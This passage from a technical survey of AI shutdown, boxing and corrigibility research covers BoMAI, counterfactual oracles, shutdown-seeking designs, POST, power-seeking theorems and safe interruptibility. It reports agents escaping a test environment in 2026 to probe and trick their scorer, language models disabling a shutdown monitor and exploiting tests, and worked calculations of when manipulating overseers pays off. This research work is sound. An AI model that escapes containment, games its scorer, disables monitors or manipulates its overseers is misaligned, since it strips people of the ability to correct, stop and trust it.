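Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well, because the diagram describes the real situation while BoMAI plans with a model it has learned from experience. In that model, the reward might be whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator entered. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model with either definition of reward fits all the evidence. Cohen's later argument about the camera and the magic box relies on the same ambiguity.

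Their solution is to make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than an otherwise similar one starts with a thousandth of its weight. If the two make equally good predictions, the evidence never closes the gap. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events during the episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen can wait until the episode is over, when there is no limit on memory.

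To help BoMAI learn its tasks, a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the chance of using the mentor falls to zero and BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They also prove a safety result: by making β small enough, designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" models as close to 1 as they like. A model is benign if, roughly, its predicted rewards don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused.

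These results depend on several assumptions about learning:

- BoMAI considers the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy as possibilities from the start. This makes it wildly impractical to run, because it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. The safety result depends on this, though the result about reward doesn't.
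- Nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

Cohen and colleagues offered preliminary evidence for the assumption about memory. They looked at successful agents in ten simulated environments and found that larger environments tended to need larger neural networks. But the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room, and they found no data on that.

In the design proposed by Cohen and colleagues, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only by light, gravitational waves, or waves or packets of matter. They also assume that the operator can't start a nuclear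 reaction with only his body and clothes, or control any particles he emits that pass through glass. They consider whether he could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person blocks only one every few years. They argue that the room limits how much information can leave during an episode, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

Even if every assumption holds, the safety result doesn't establish how long BoMAI takes to become safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that an open door ends its reward, well before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans. The mentor could teach it this early on. This is plausible, but they argue for it only informally, and a later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still does not prove it.

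### An oracle that earns reward only for unread answers

An oracle can affect the world through its answers even if its box is otherwise perfect. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, that the oracle knows which one, and that release would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer.

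Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated checker then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and read the answer afterwards. Let F be the quantity they have asked about, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a variable that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

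I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, one that gives the highest expected score when o is the expected value of F. The oracle's best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the value it expects if nobody reads what it says.

For example, suppose erasures happen 1% of the time and the operators ask for a company's share price next month. Without a forecast, the price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. A published forecast of 100 would leave these chances unchanged, but a forecast of 0 would cause a panic and send the price to 0. Let the score be

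1 − ((F − o) / 100)²

The counterfactual oracle's expected reward is 0.01 times its expected score in an erasure, plus 0.99 times 0:

| Forecast | Ordinary oracle's expected score | Counterfactual oracle's score in an erasure | Counterfactual oracle's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

The ordinary oracle does slightly better with a forecast that bankrupts the company, because the forecast causes the outcome it predicts. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 100. It also gains nothing from a message that would persuade readers to release it, because they read the message only after its reward is fixed at 0. As in the repair that Everitt and colleagues described for the share-price predictor, the oracle can still influence people but no longer has an incentive to.

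Operators can use 99% of the answers, but the oracle learns only from the other 1%, so it would have to answer about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Rare erasures also leave less room for error elsewhere in the design. Suppose a flaw gave a released oracle a 2% chance of obtaining a reward of 1. A manipulative answer that scored 0 in an erasure would have an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, twice that of the honest forecast.

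The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only for answers that nobody read.

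The automated checker must be impossible to manipulate, since only it reads the answer when there is an erasure. It must also be able to measure the outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the answer. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

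Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth oracle", which limits the oracle's ability to escape rather than its incentive to do so. The oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers think are safe, such as yes and no. It would still prefer an answer that led to its release, but no such answer is on the list. This protection can fail if people combine answers. Even if messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. Because people read every answer, the oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions.

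### Giving a boxed system a reason to shut itself down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops Goldstein and Robinson's idea of systems that seek their own shutdown. The system's main goal is to press its off-switch, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't press it. The designers put the system in two nested sandboxes, with the switch between them. They make the outer sandbox as strong as possible but the inner one deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also let the system reach the switch quickly.

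For example, if the designers worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public website and shut the system down as soon as it visits the site. If they worry about manipulation, they can give the system puzzles about what people are thinking that are easier than manipulating someone, and let it out of the inner sandbox when it solves them. A system too weak to reach the switch does useful work, while a dangerous one turns itself off.

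Soares and colleagues worried that a system might do harm to get the button pressed. Conitzer's design is meant to make the button easy to reach for any system capable of such harm. The danger is a system that can manipulate people but can't solve the puzzles.

Conitzer also sketches a theorem, which concludes that developers will never create a dangerous system. It represents a system's capabilities as a list of separate abilities. For every dangerous combination, it assumes that there is a weaker one, lower in every ability, for which four things are true:

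1. Any system at least as capable as the weaker combination can leave the inner sandbox.
2. Before creating the dangerous system, developers finish testing one whose capabilities lie between the two.
3. The system they test immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
4. The developers then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

The proof is by contradiction. If developers had created a dangerous system, they would already have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and would have stopped before building the dangerous one.

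Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show how hard it would be to make the method foolproof. The designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and capabilities must not jump from harmless to dangerous between tests. The system also has to pursue the goal it was given, in the intended order. If its training had taught it to complete every objective, it might finish its secondary task before shutting down, perhaps making major changes to the world first. Finally, the method assumes that people won't repeatedly respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would defeat the purpose of the switch.

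### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, added in a summary of the same title that the agents also gave this reason most often in their written reasoning. They wanted the information so that they could trick the scorer or tamper with it.

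This evidence is limited because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to its actions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it described those agents as often unreliable.

If METR is right about the motive, the situation contained a path that BoMAI's design removes:

action → outside world → knowledge of the scorer → later actions → score

For BoMAI, opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it learns outside can help it earn more reward in that episode. OpenAI's agents, however, could leave their environment and continue the same task. An objective limited to the current task would not have removed their incentive to leave, because the information they sought outside could help with that task.

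The assumption that the box was sealed was also false. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026), a preprint, likewise attributes the escape to failures of both the model's alignment and its isolation. The incident doesn't refute the theorem about BoMAI, because the agents were not designed like BoMAI and their environment didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The agents also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents' reasons for investigating the scoring system came partly from this belief, so an accurate diagram of the system would have understated those reasons. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues needed their assumption about memory because an agent that wrongly believes the outside world is useful to it can still have a reason to leave its box.

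These models also assume that each agent maximises its own reward. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Some of them thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have believed they had little to lose. But if any of them gave up a real chance of success to help the others, a diagram whose only utility is the agent's own score would not have predicted it.

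## Formal approaches that do not start from influence diagrams

An influence diagram describes a particular decision problem, with a utility the analyst has already specified. Other formal work starts from conditions on the agent's preferences, or from the range of goals it might have. Some of this work deals only with shutdown.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with a press to the outcome without one, or the reverse, reliably tries to bring about the outcome it prefers. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it doesn't care about attempts at manipulation in themselves. Thornley also argues that such preferences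 are hard to avoid, because agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have them, and that agents patient enough to be useful will give something up in advance to get the outcome they prefer.

Unlike the theorems of Soares and colleagues, these results don't require a utility function. They also suggest looking for a solution among agents that violate at least one of the conditions, because designers can't be sure that any other agent will leave the button alone.

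Thornley later proposed agents with incomplete preferences. Thorstad (2026) explains the central rule, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under POST, the agent can prefer one trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) to another only if both have the same length. Shutdown shortens a trajectory, so the agent has no preference between shutting down and carrying on.

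No utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose a short trajectory earns 1 coin, and two long ones earn 3 and 4. The agent prefers 4 coins to 3, but has no preference between the short trajectory and either long one. A utility function would have to assign the short trajectory the same utility as each long one, yet assign the two long ones different utilities.

Thornley calls this lack of preference a "preferential gap", which differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options starts to prefer one as soon as it improves slightly. Soares and colleagues could make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by choosing exactly the right reward for shutdown, but any small change would give the agent a preference. A preferential gap can survive such changes.

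POST still needs a rule for choosing between uncertain plans. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a version in which the agent compares plans only at equal lengths. Suppose it can give up 1 coin to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Plan | Coins if shut down early | Coins if it runs to the end | Chance of early shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
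| Obstruct the button | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

An agent that maximises expected coins obstructs the shutdown button, but an agent that compares only trajectories of equal length does not, because obstruction loses it a coin whether it runs for a short or a long time.

Hudson objects that this procedure treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. After such a command, the agent might therefore keep preparing for a future it will almost certainly not have.

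Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in small gridworlds in 2026. Thorstad describes the two scores they used, in which L is the length of the trajectory and C is the number of coins collected:

Neutrality = −Σ_l Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ_l Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / (most coins the agent could expect at length l)

Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. However, a perfectly neutral agent with two available lengths chooses the longer one half the time, even if this means pressing a button that delays its shutdown. The agent reliably leaves the button alone only if interfering with it has some disadvantage for the agent.

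Neutrality also lowers the agent's performance. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent that does as well as possible at each length has perfect Usefulness but collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent chooses the long life and collects 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that what they call Usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

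POST addresses only one of the five problems, off-switch integrity. It assumes that designers can train an agent to have these unusual preferences and that shutdown changes trajectory length in a way the agent recognises.

### Making a goal accept updates

Hudson changes the agent's reward instead. The method modifies nearly any goal so that the agent accepts changes, including shutdown, made through channels the designers have specified.

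Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request half the time. A detour to a button disables the tile, but the delay reduces the value of the target to 9. The designers let the robot refuse requests at no cost, so that it no longer gains by making the detour. They then reward it for choosing action a in state s with

Q(s, a, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

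Here Q is the total discounted reward the robot would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. The bonus δ can be any positive number, such as 0.1:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing updates | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refusing updates | 9 | 9 |
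| Detour to the button, accepting updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The best choice is now to take the direct route and accept a shutdown if it comes. The agent must be myopic and maximise only this immediate reward, but the prediction Q still takes the future into account. The agent receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it can't raise that reward by using the action to alter its goal.

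Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance before anyone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal performs better as judged by the original goal. The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on which goal it has.

The drawback is that designers must give the agent a way to refuse shutdown without losing reward, then rely on the new reward to stop it from using that option. Every other way of blocking a request must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, because the method doesn't discourage blocking that leaves the reward unchanged. The prediction Q is also calculated as if the agent will refuse updates, so the agent chooses its route as if no update will ever take effect. Like an agent with utility indifference, it has no reason to maintain the shutdown equipment.

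Hudson accepts that such an agent could disable its off-switch as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. An extension of the method penalises the agent for building helpers that won't accept updates, but the designers have to know which actions would create such helpers.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the shutdown task, two tiles on the way to the target could send a shutdown signal, but only one used a designated channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other tile and accept any shutdown from the designated one. Agents with the transformed reward usually did this, while standard agents almost never did. Neither rewarding agents for accepting updates nor forcing them to accept updates solved the problem. In the other task, agents picked fruit and received an update if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. A large reward for updates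 worked nearly as well as the transformation, but it often led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and look for unripe fruit to pick under supervision.

A further experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if told only to pass the tests, and 1% of the time if told to pursue the transformed goal. The prompt described this goal, so the result shows that the models can follow such an instruction. It does not show what would happen if the new reward were used in training.

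The method is meant to make an agent accept shutdown and authorised corrections, and to remove its reasons for deliberately changing its own goal. It does not address reward gaming, because it preserves whatever the original reward favours. The models exploited the tests about 90% of the time under either goal.

### Do the theorems show that shutdown will fail?

Thorstad questions whether theorems about shutdown support the fear that people could not switch off an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential). Thorstad argues that the existing arguments need substantial further assumptions to establish that people could not switch off such a system.

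Thornley's theorem concerns an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request could change them. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request also gives an AI system evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. A system that cares about people's wishes may also object to disabling the shutdown button after they have asked it to stop. It would then violate Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about attempted manipulation in itself.

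Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that designers need this aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent that doesn't always do what people want might still care enough to heed an emphatic warning.

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, and concedes that some leading AI systems already resist shutdown in some situations. Opponents of the argument from experiments are also unlikely to deny that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist it too. But resistance in those experiments does not establish that systems would resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe.

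This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as predictions. But it relies on the agent caring about human preferences or learning from the request, and Carey wanted an off-switch that does not depend on such assumptions. A system on course for a catastrophe is also less likely than an average system to have good goals. A warning might stop a system that has merely made a mistake, but one that is indifferent to people may only learn from it that they are about to press the button.

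### Five utilities in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* covers more than shutdown. In place of a single reward function, it gives the agent five separate utilities. In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. In order of priority, the utilities are:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
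2. **Switch access.** It incurs a penalty equal to any change in its estimate of the probability that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It incurs a penalty for changing the values it expects for a set of auxiliary goals, an extension of attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see the whole state.
5. **The task.** It gets the ordinary utility of its work, which must lie between −B and B.

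The agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The weights fall sharply enough that the task can never outweigh a safety term. For example, if B is 10, the agent can gain at most 20 from the task by changing its action. If the task has a weight of 1 and truthfulness a weight of 1,000, telling a lie lowers the sum by 2,000. Three inequalities specify how far apart the weights must be.

The paper proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy gives first priority to waiting for approval, followed by preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, minimising its impact and, last, pursuing the task. This holds even if the human is imperfectly rational, and regardless of what the human and the agent can each observe. In Garber and colleagues' example about deleting files, the agent would therefore always wait, which lowers the expected payoff unless the agent also tells the human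 which code it has.

The truthfulness term does not require the agent to say anything, so an agent that stays silent gets the maximum score on it. An agent could also mislead the human with true statements. The proof that the design benefits the human therefore assumes vigilance and caution, in Carey and Everitt's sense. The paper shows that without such assumptions, an agent can be corrigible and still make the human worse off.

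In practice, an agent would have to learn these utilities and might not find the best policy. For a single round, the bound on the probability of a safety failure is proportional to the size of these errors. The guarantee for several rounds is much narrower than it first appears. Let γ be the discount factor and M the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. Every safety margin must exceed

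2Mγ / (1 − γ)

The margin for caution is less than α₄. None of the safety weights is smaller than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value utility in the next round less than a ninth as much as utility now. With γ at 0.1 and the same errors, the bound on the probability of failure over five rounds is 11,111 times the bound for one round.

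The paper also proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and violates corrigibility if the program stops. A method for predicting whether any agent will ever violate corrigibility could therefore also predict whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible in general. An auditor can avoid this result by checking only a fixed number of steps, and the paper argues that such checks can be efficient and keep the system's details private.

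The five utilities directly address off-switch integrity and side effects. They also give some protection against tampering, and any helpers the agent creates must inherit the utilities. But the designers have to hard-wire the utilities and protect them from attackers, and a badly learned measure of truthfulness or impact would still leave room for reward gaming. The design also doesn't confine the agent to a box.

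### Planning in an altered world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers use that model to build a second one that differs from reality in a way they choose. The agent works out the best action in the second model and then performs it in the real world.

For an off-switch, the designers leave the button's effect out of the planning world, so the planning agent carries on after a press that would stop the real agent. The planning agent therefore has no direct reason to make a press more or less likely. Utility indifference also removes this reason, but by changing the agent's reward instead of its model of the world.

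Two other safety mechanisms work in the same way. One stops the agent after a fixed time, in case its human overseers can no longer act. The other stops it if the utility it expects in the planning world exceeds a limit, which might mean that it has rapidly become more powerful. The paper also describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Finally, it describes a terminal through which people can correct the reward function without giving the agent a direct incentive to manipulate them.

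According to the paper, only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward function, while the agent in the real world simply performs the actions that the plan selects. On this view, the objection that an intelligent agent would notice the trick and remove these mechanisms to earn more reward confuses the two agents.

Removing the button's effect from the planning world doesn't remove every incentive to interfere with it. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it considers threatening people to make them help. The people in its model believe the button works, so the threat is more persuasive if the agent first blocks their access to it. The agent could also damage the button because its learned model is wrong or because it tries a random action while exploring.

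This approach closely resembles the influence diagrams used elsewhere in the field. It has the same decision and utility nodes but uses two diagrams, one for the world in which the agent learns and one for the world in which it plans. These diagrams specify how to build the agent, whereas Everitt and colleagues mainly use theirs to find incentives in an existing design. The same graphical criterion also applies to the planning diagram. Removing the button's effect cuts one path to utility, but the paperclip example contains another, through people's reactions.

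Counterfactual planning addresses off-switch integrity and manipulation of the reward function. The paper also applies the method to an oracle, which is relevant to boxing. The method does not provide a way to write a good reward function. The agent must learn a reasonably accurate model of the world and use a separate planner, so that designers can change the model without losing control of what the real agent does.

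### Power under most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues asked in 2021 what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. They measured an agent's power in a state by the average value it could attain from there over a distribution of reward functions. *The Veto Variable*, which reviews their work, loosely describes power in this sense as keeping options open.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three exits, each leading to a different final state. Shutdown is also a final state, and the agent's reward depends only on which final state it reaches. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an optimal agent enters the room in the other 18. If each reward is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected reward is 0.5 for shutdown and 0.75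 for the room, where the agent can choose the best of three states.

The theorem generalises this reasoning to environments with certain symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which people can shut an agent down have these symmetries. The theorem applies to agents that follow an optimal policy. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, not to the probability that a particular training method will produce one of them.

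The standard objection is that designers don't choose reward functions at random, and that training may not produce an agent that maximises reward. Turner himself has made the second point. The philosopher Gallow argued in 2025 that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. He found biases towards preserving one's desires and keeping more choices available, but none that makes self-preservation more likely than not.

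In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that don't choose optimally, provided that changing a parameter can direct them towards different goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramár tried to connect the argument to training. They considered an agent in a new situation, where it could shut down or reach states it could keep returning to. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that the agent was equally likely to have learned any reward function that led to optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training.

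If an agent is sufficiently patient, swapping the rewards of two unvisited states can turn any reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. The more states the agent could return to, the less likely a reward function is to favour shutdown.

Thorstad objects that training on some situations teaches an agent about others. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Krakovna and Kramár's assumption rules out this kind of learning. The assumption might be more reasonable if shutdown differed greatly from anything in training, but their theorem does not show that it does.

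The power-seeking theorems suggest why many agents might resist shutdown, and the same reasoning would apply to leaving a box if the outside world offered more options. They don't address reward gaming or tampering, because they treat the reward function as fixed and correct. The theorems are useful when nobody knows which goal an agent will have, whereas an influence diagram shows what an agent gains under a specified goal.

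### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent can have a reason to avoid human override without any assumption about how common different goals are. Let X be how much of its goal the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever overrode it. If v is the probability of an override and L the expected loss from one, the agent expects to achieve

X − vL

With everything else fixed, reducing v helps the agent if L is positive. The paper concedes that this is nearly true by definition, so the strength of the argument depends on when its conditions hold. The goal must take time to achieve, and the agent must regard the goal as settled, meaning it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything or catch its mistakes. The robot in the off-switch game doesn't meet the second condition because it learns from the human's decision. The argument also assumes complete preferences,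 so it doesn't apply to the agents Thornley proposed.

An incentive to reduce v doesn't mean that any particular way of doing so is worthwhile. Suppose X is 100, v is 0.2 and L is 50, so the possibility of override costs the agent 10. A campaign to influence its overseers would cost 1 and have a 50% chance of recovering 6. It would also have a 10% chance of provoking an override that costs 60. Compared with accepting the risk, the agent would gain

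0.5 × 6 − 1 − 0.1 × (60 − 10) = −3

If the chance of provoking an override fell to 2%, the agent would gain 1 and the campaign would be worthwhile. Removing humanity altogether could be much worse for the agent if it relied on people for electricity and maintenance.

The paper's most distinctive claim is that an agent whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by destroying humanity, but might still gain by manipulating the people who can override it. If 1,000 overseers serve a population of 8 billion, they make up one eight-millionth of it. Assuming everyone's welfare counts equally and starts at the same level, manipulation that destroyed all the overseers' welfare would lower the total by only that fraction, and any larger gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

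This argument fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright or treats loss of control over the agent as a harm to everyone. It also fails if the agent expects oversight to improve its work enough to be worth keeping. The paper accepts that researchers disagree about whether real systems have settled goals. Without evidence about the probabilities and costs, its formula can't predict what a system will do.

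The account therefore applies mainly to off-switch integrity and to corrections of an agent's goal. It doesn't explain reward gaming or side effects in general. To distinguish earning overseers' trust from manipulating them, the paper returns to an influence diagram:

policy → conduct → overseers' observations → decision to override → outcome

policy → overseers' observations

An agent can use either honest good conduct or deception to affect the outcome through what its overseers observe, so the ordinary criterion allows an instrumental control incentive in both cases. The paper instead tests whether the agent would still gain by influencing those observations if its actual conduct could not affect them. If so, it has an incentive to manipulate the observations. The diagram can represent this difference, but the analyst still has to establish whether the agent can deceive its overseers and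 whether doing so would be worth the risk.

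## Whether trained systems act on the incentives

An influence diagram of a training setup shows what a policy would gain under the training objective. Training adjusts a system until it scores well in the situations it meets, but several aims can lead to the same behaviour in those situations. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to pursue the reward itself or just clean floors. Nobody could tell which until the robot met a situation where the two aims lead to different actions, such as finding the button that delivers the reward. Predicting what a trained system will do therefore also requires an account of how it learns.

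### Does training produce systems that pursue reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner argues that training will not usually produce such agents. The argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which high reward strengthens the computations that produced an action and makes that action more likely in similar situations. In the robot's case, these are computations for finding and picking up rubbish. If the robot later works out that a button delivers its reward, its training has not taught it to act for the sake of the button. It might also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press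 buttons instead of collecting rubbish, which would give it the same reason to refuse as an agent that protects its utility function.

One objection is that training selects systems with high reward, so it should select systems that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it did not produce people who try to maximise it. Theorems show that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

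However, this reply works only while getting reward requires doing the task. If the agent finds a way during training to get reward without doing the task, selection favours the behaviour that gets the reward, whatever computations produce it. Turner himself advises keeping the button away from the system until the system can model the effects of pressing it, because a system that pressed it by accident early on would become more likely to press it again.

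Whether a system pursues reward also depends on how it learns. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's reply to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that estimates future reward and searches for actions that increase the estimate seems closer to pursuing reward than one that has only acquired habits. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning that is already about reward. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022 and has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely. The agents in the July 2026 incident did reason about their scorer, but this doesn't show whether they valued a high score for its own sake.

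### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more important ones from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot learns that trips outside often end without reward, it may start to stay indoors, even though its designers still want it to fetch the boxes from outside.

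To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) determines where interruptions can start, and θ limits how likely they are. An agent is safely interruptible if π eventually does as well as the best policy would without further interruptions. θ has to start below 1 and rise towards 1, because an agent that always stopped at the same place would never learn what lay beyond it.

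An agent that takes interruptions into account can fail this test. In one example, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step, or 1 at every step by a route where an interruption may force it to take a step without reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the second is worth less than 1.75, so the agent takes the first option and avoids interruption.

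Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not, although a small change fixes it. They also constructed an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment and is safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the framework assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward function and that interruptions work as intended. An agent that ignores interruptions also won't prepare for them. Operators who shut an agent down every night would want it to leave its work in good order first. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

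### Q-learning and Sarsa in one gridworld

Both algorithms store an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. If the step brings reward r and leads to state s′, the targets are:

Q-learning: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose an agent in a gridworld earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps. The second step enters a cell where a supervisor interrupts the agent half the time, forcing it aside and ending the episode with no further gain or loss. Another route takes six steps and passes a button that disables the interruptions. There is no discounting.

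The interruption cell is two steps from the goal, so continuing from there is worth 10 − 2 = 8, while stepping aside is worth 0. The two algorithms therefore value the step into that cell differently:

Q-learning: −1 + max(8, 0) = 7

Sarsa: −1 + (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0) = 3

Including the first step gives these values for the whole route:

| Route | Q-learning's estimate | Sarsa's estimate | Actual average |
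|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| By way of the button | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Q-learning takes the direct route and leaves the off-switch alone, although it gets less reward this way, while Sarsa disables the switch. Q-learning behaves this way because its estimate ignores the possibility of interruption by assuming that it will be able to take the best action at the next step, not because it is deferring to its supervisor.

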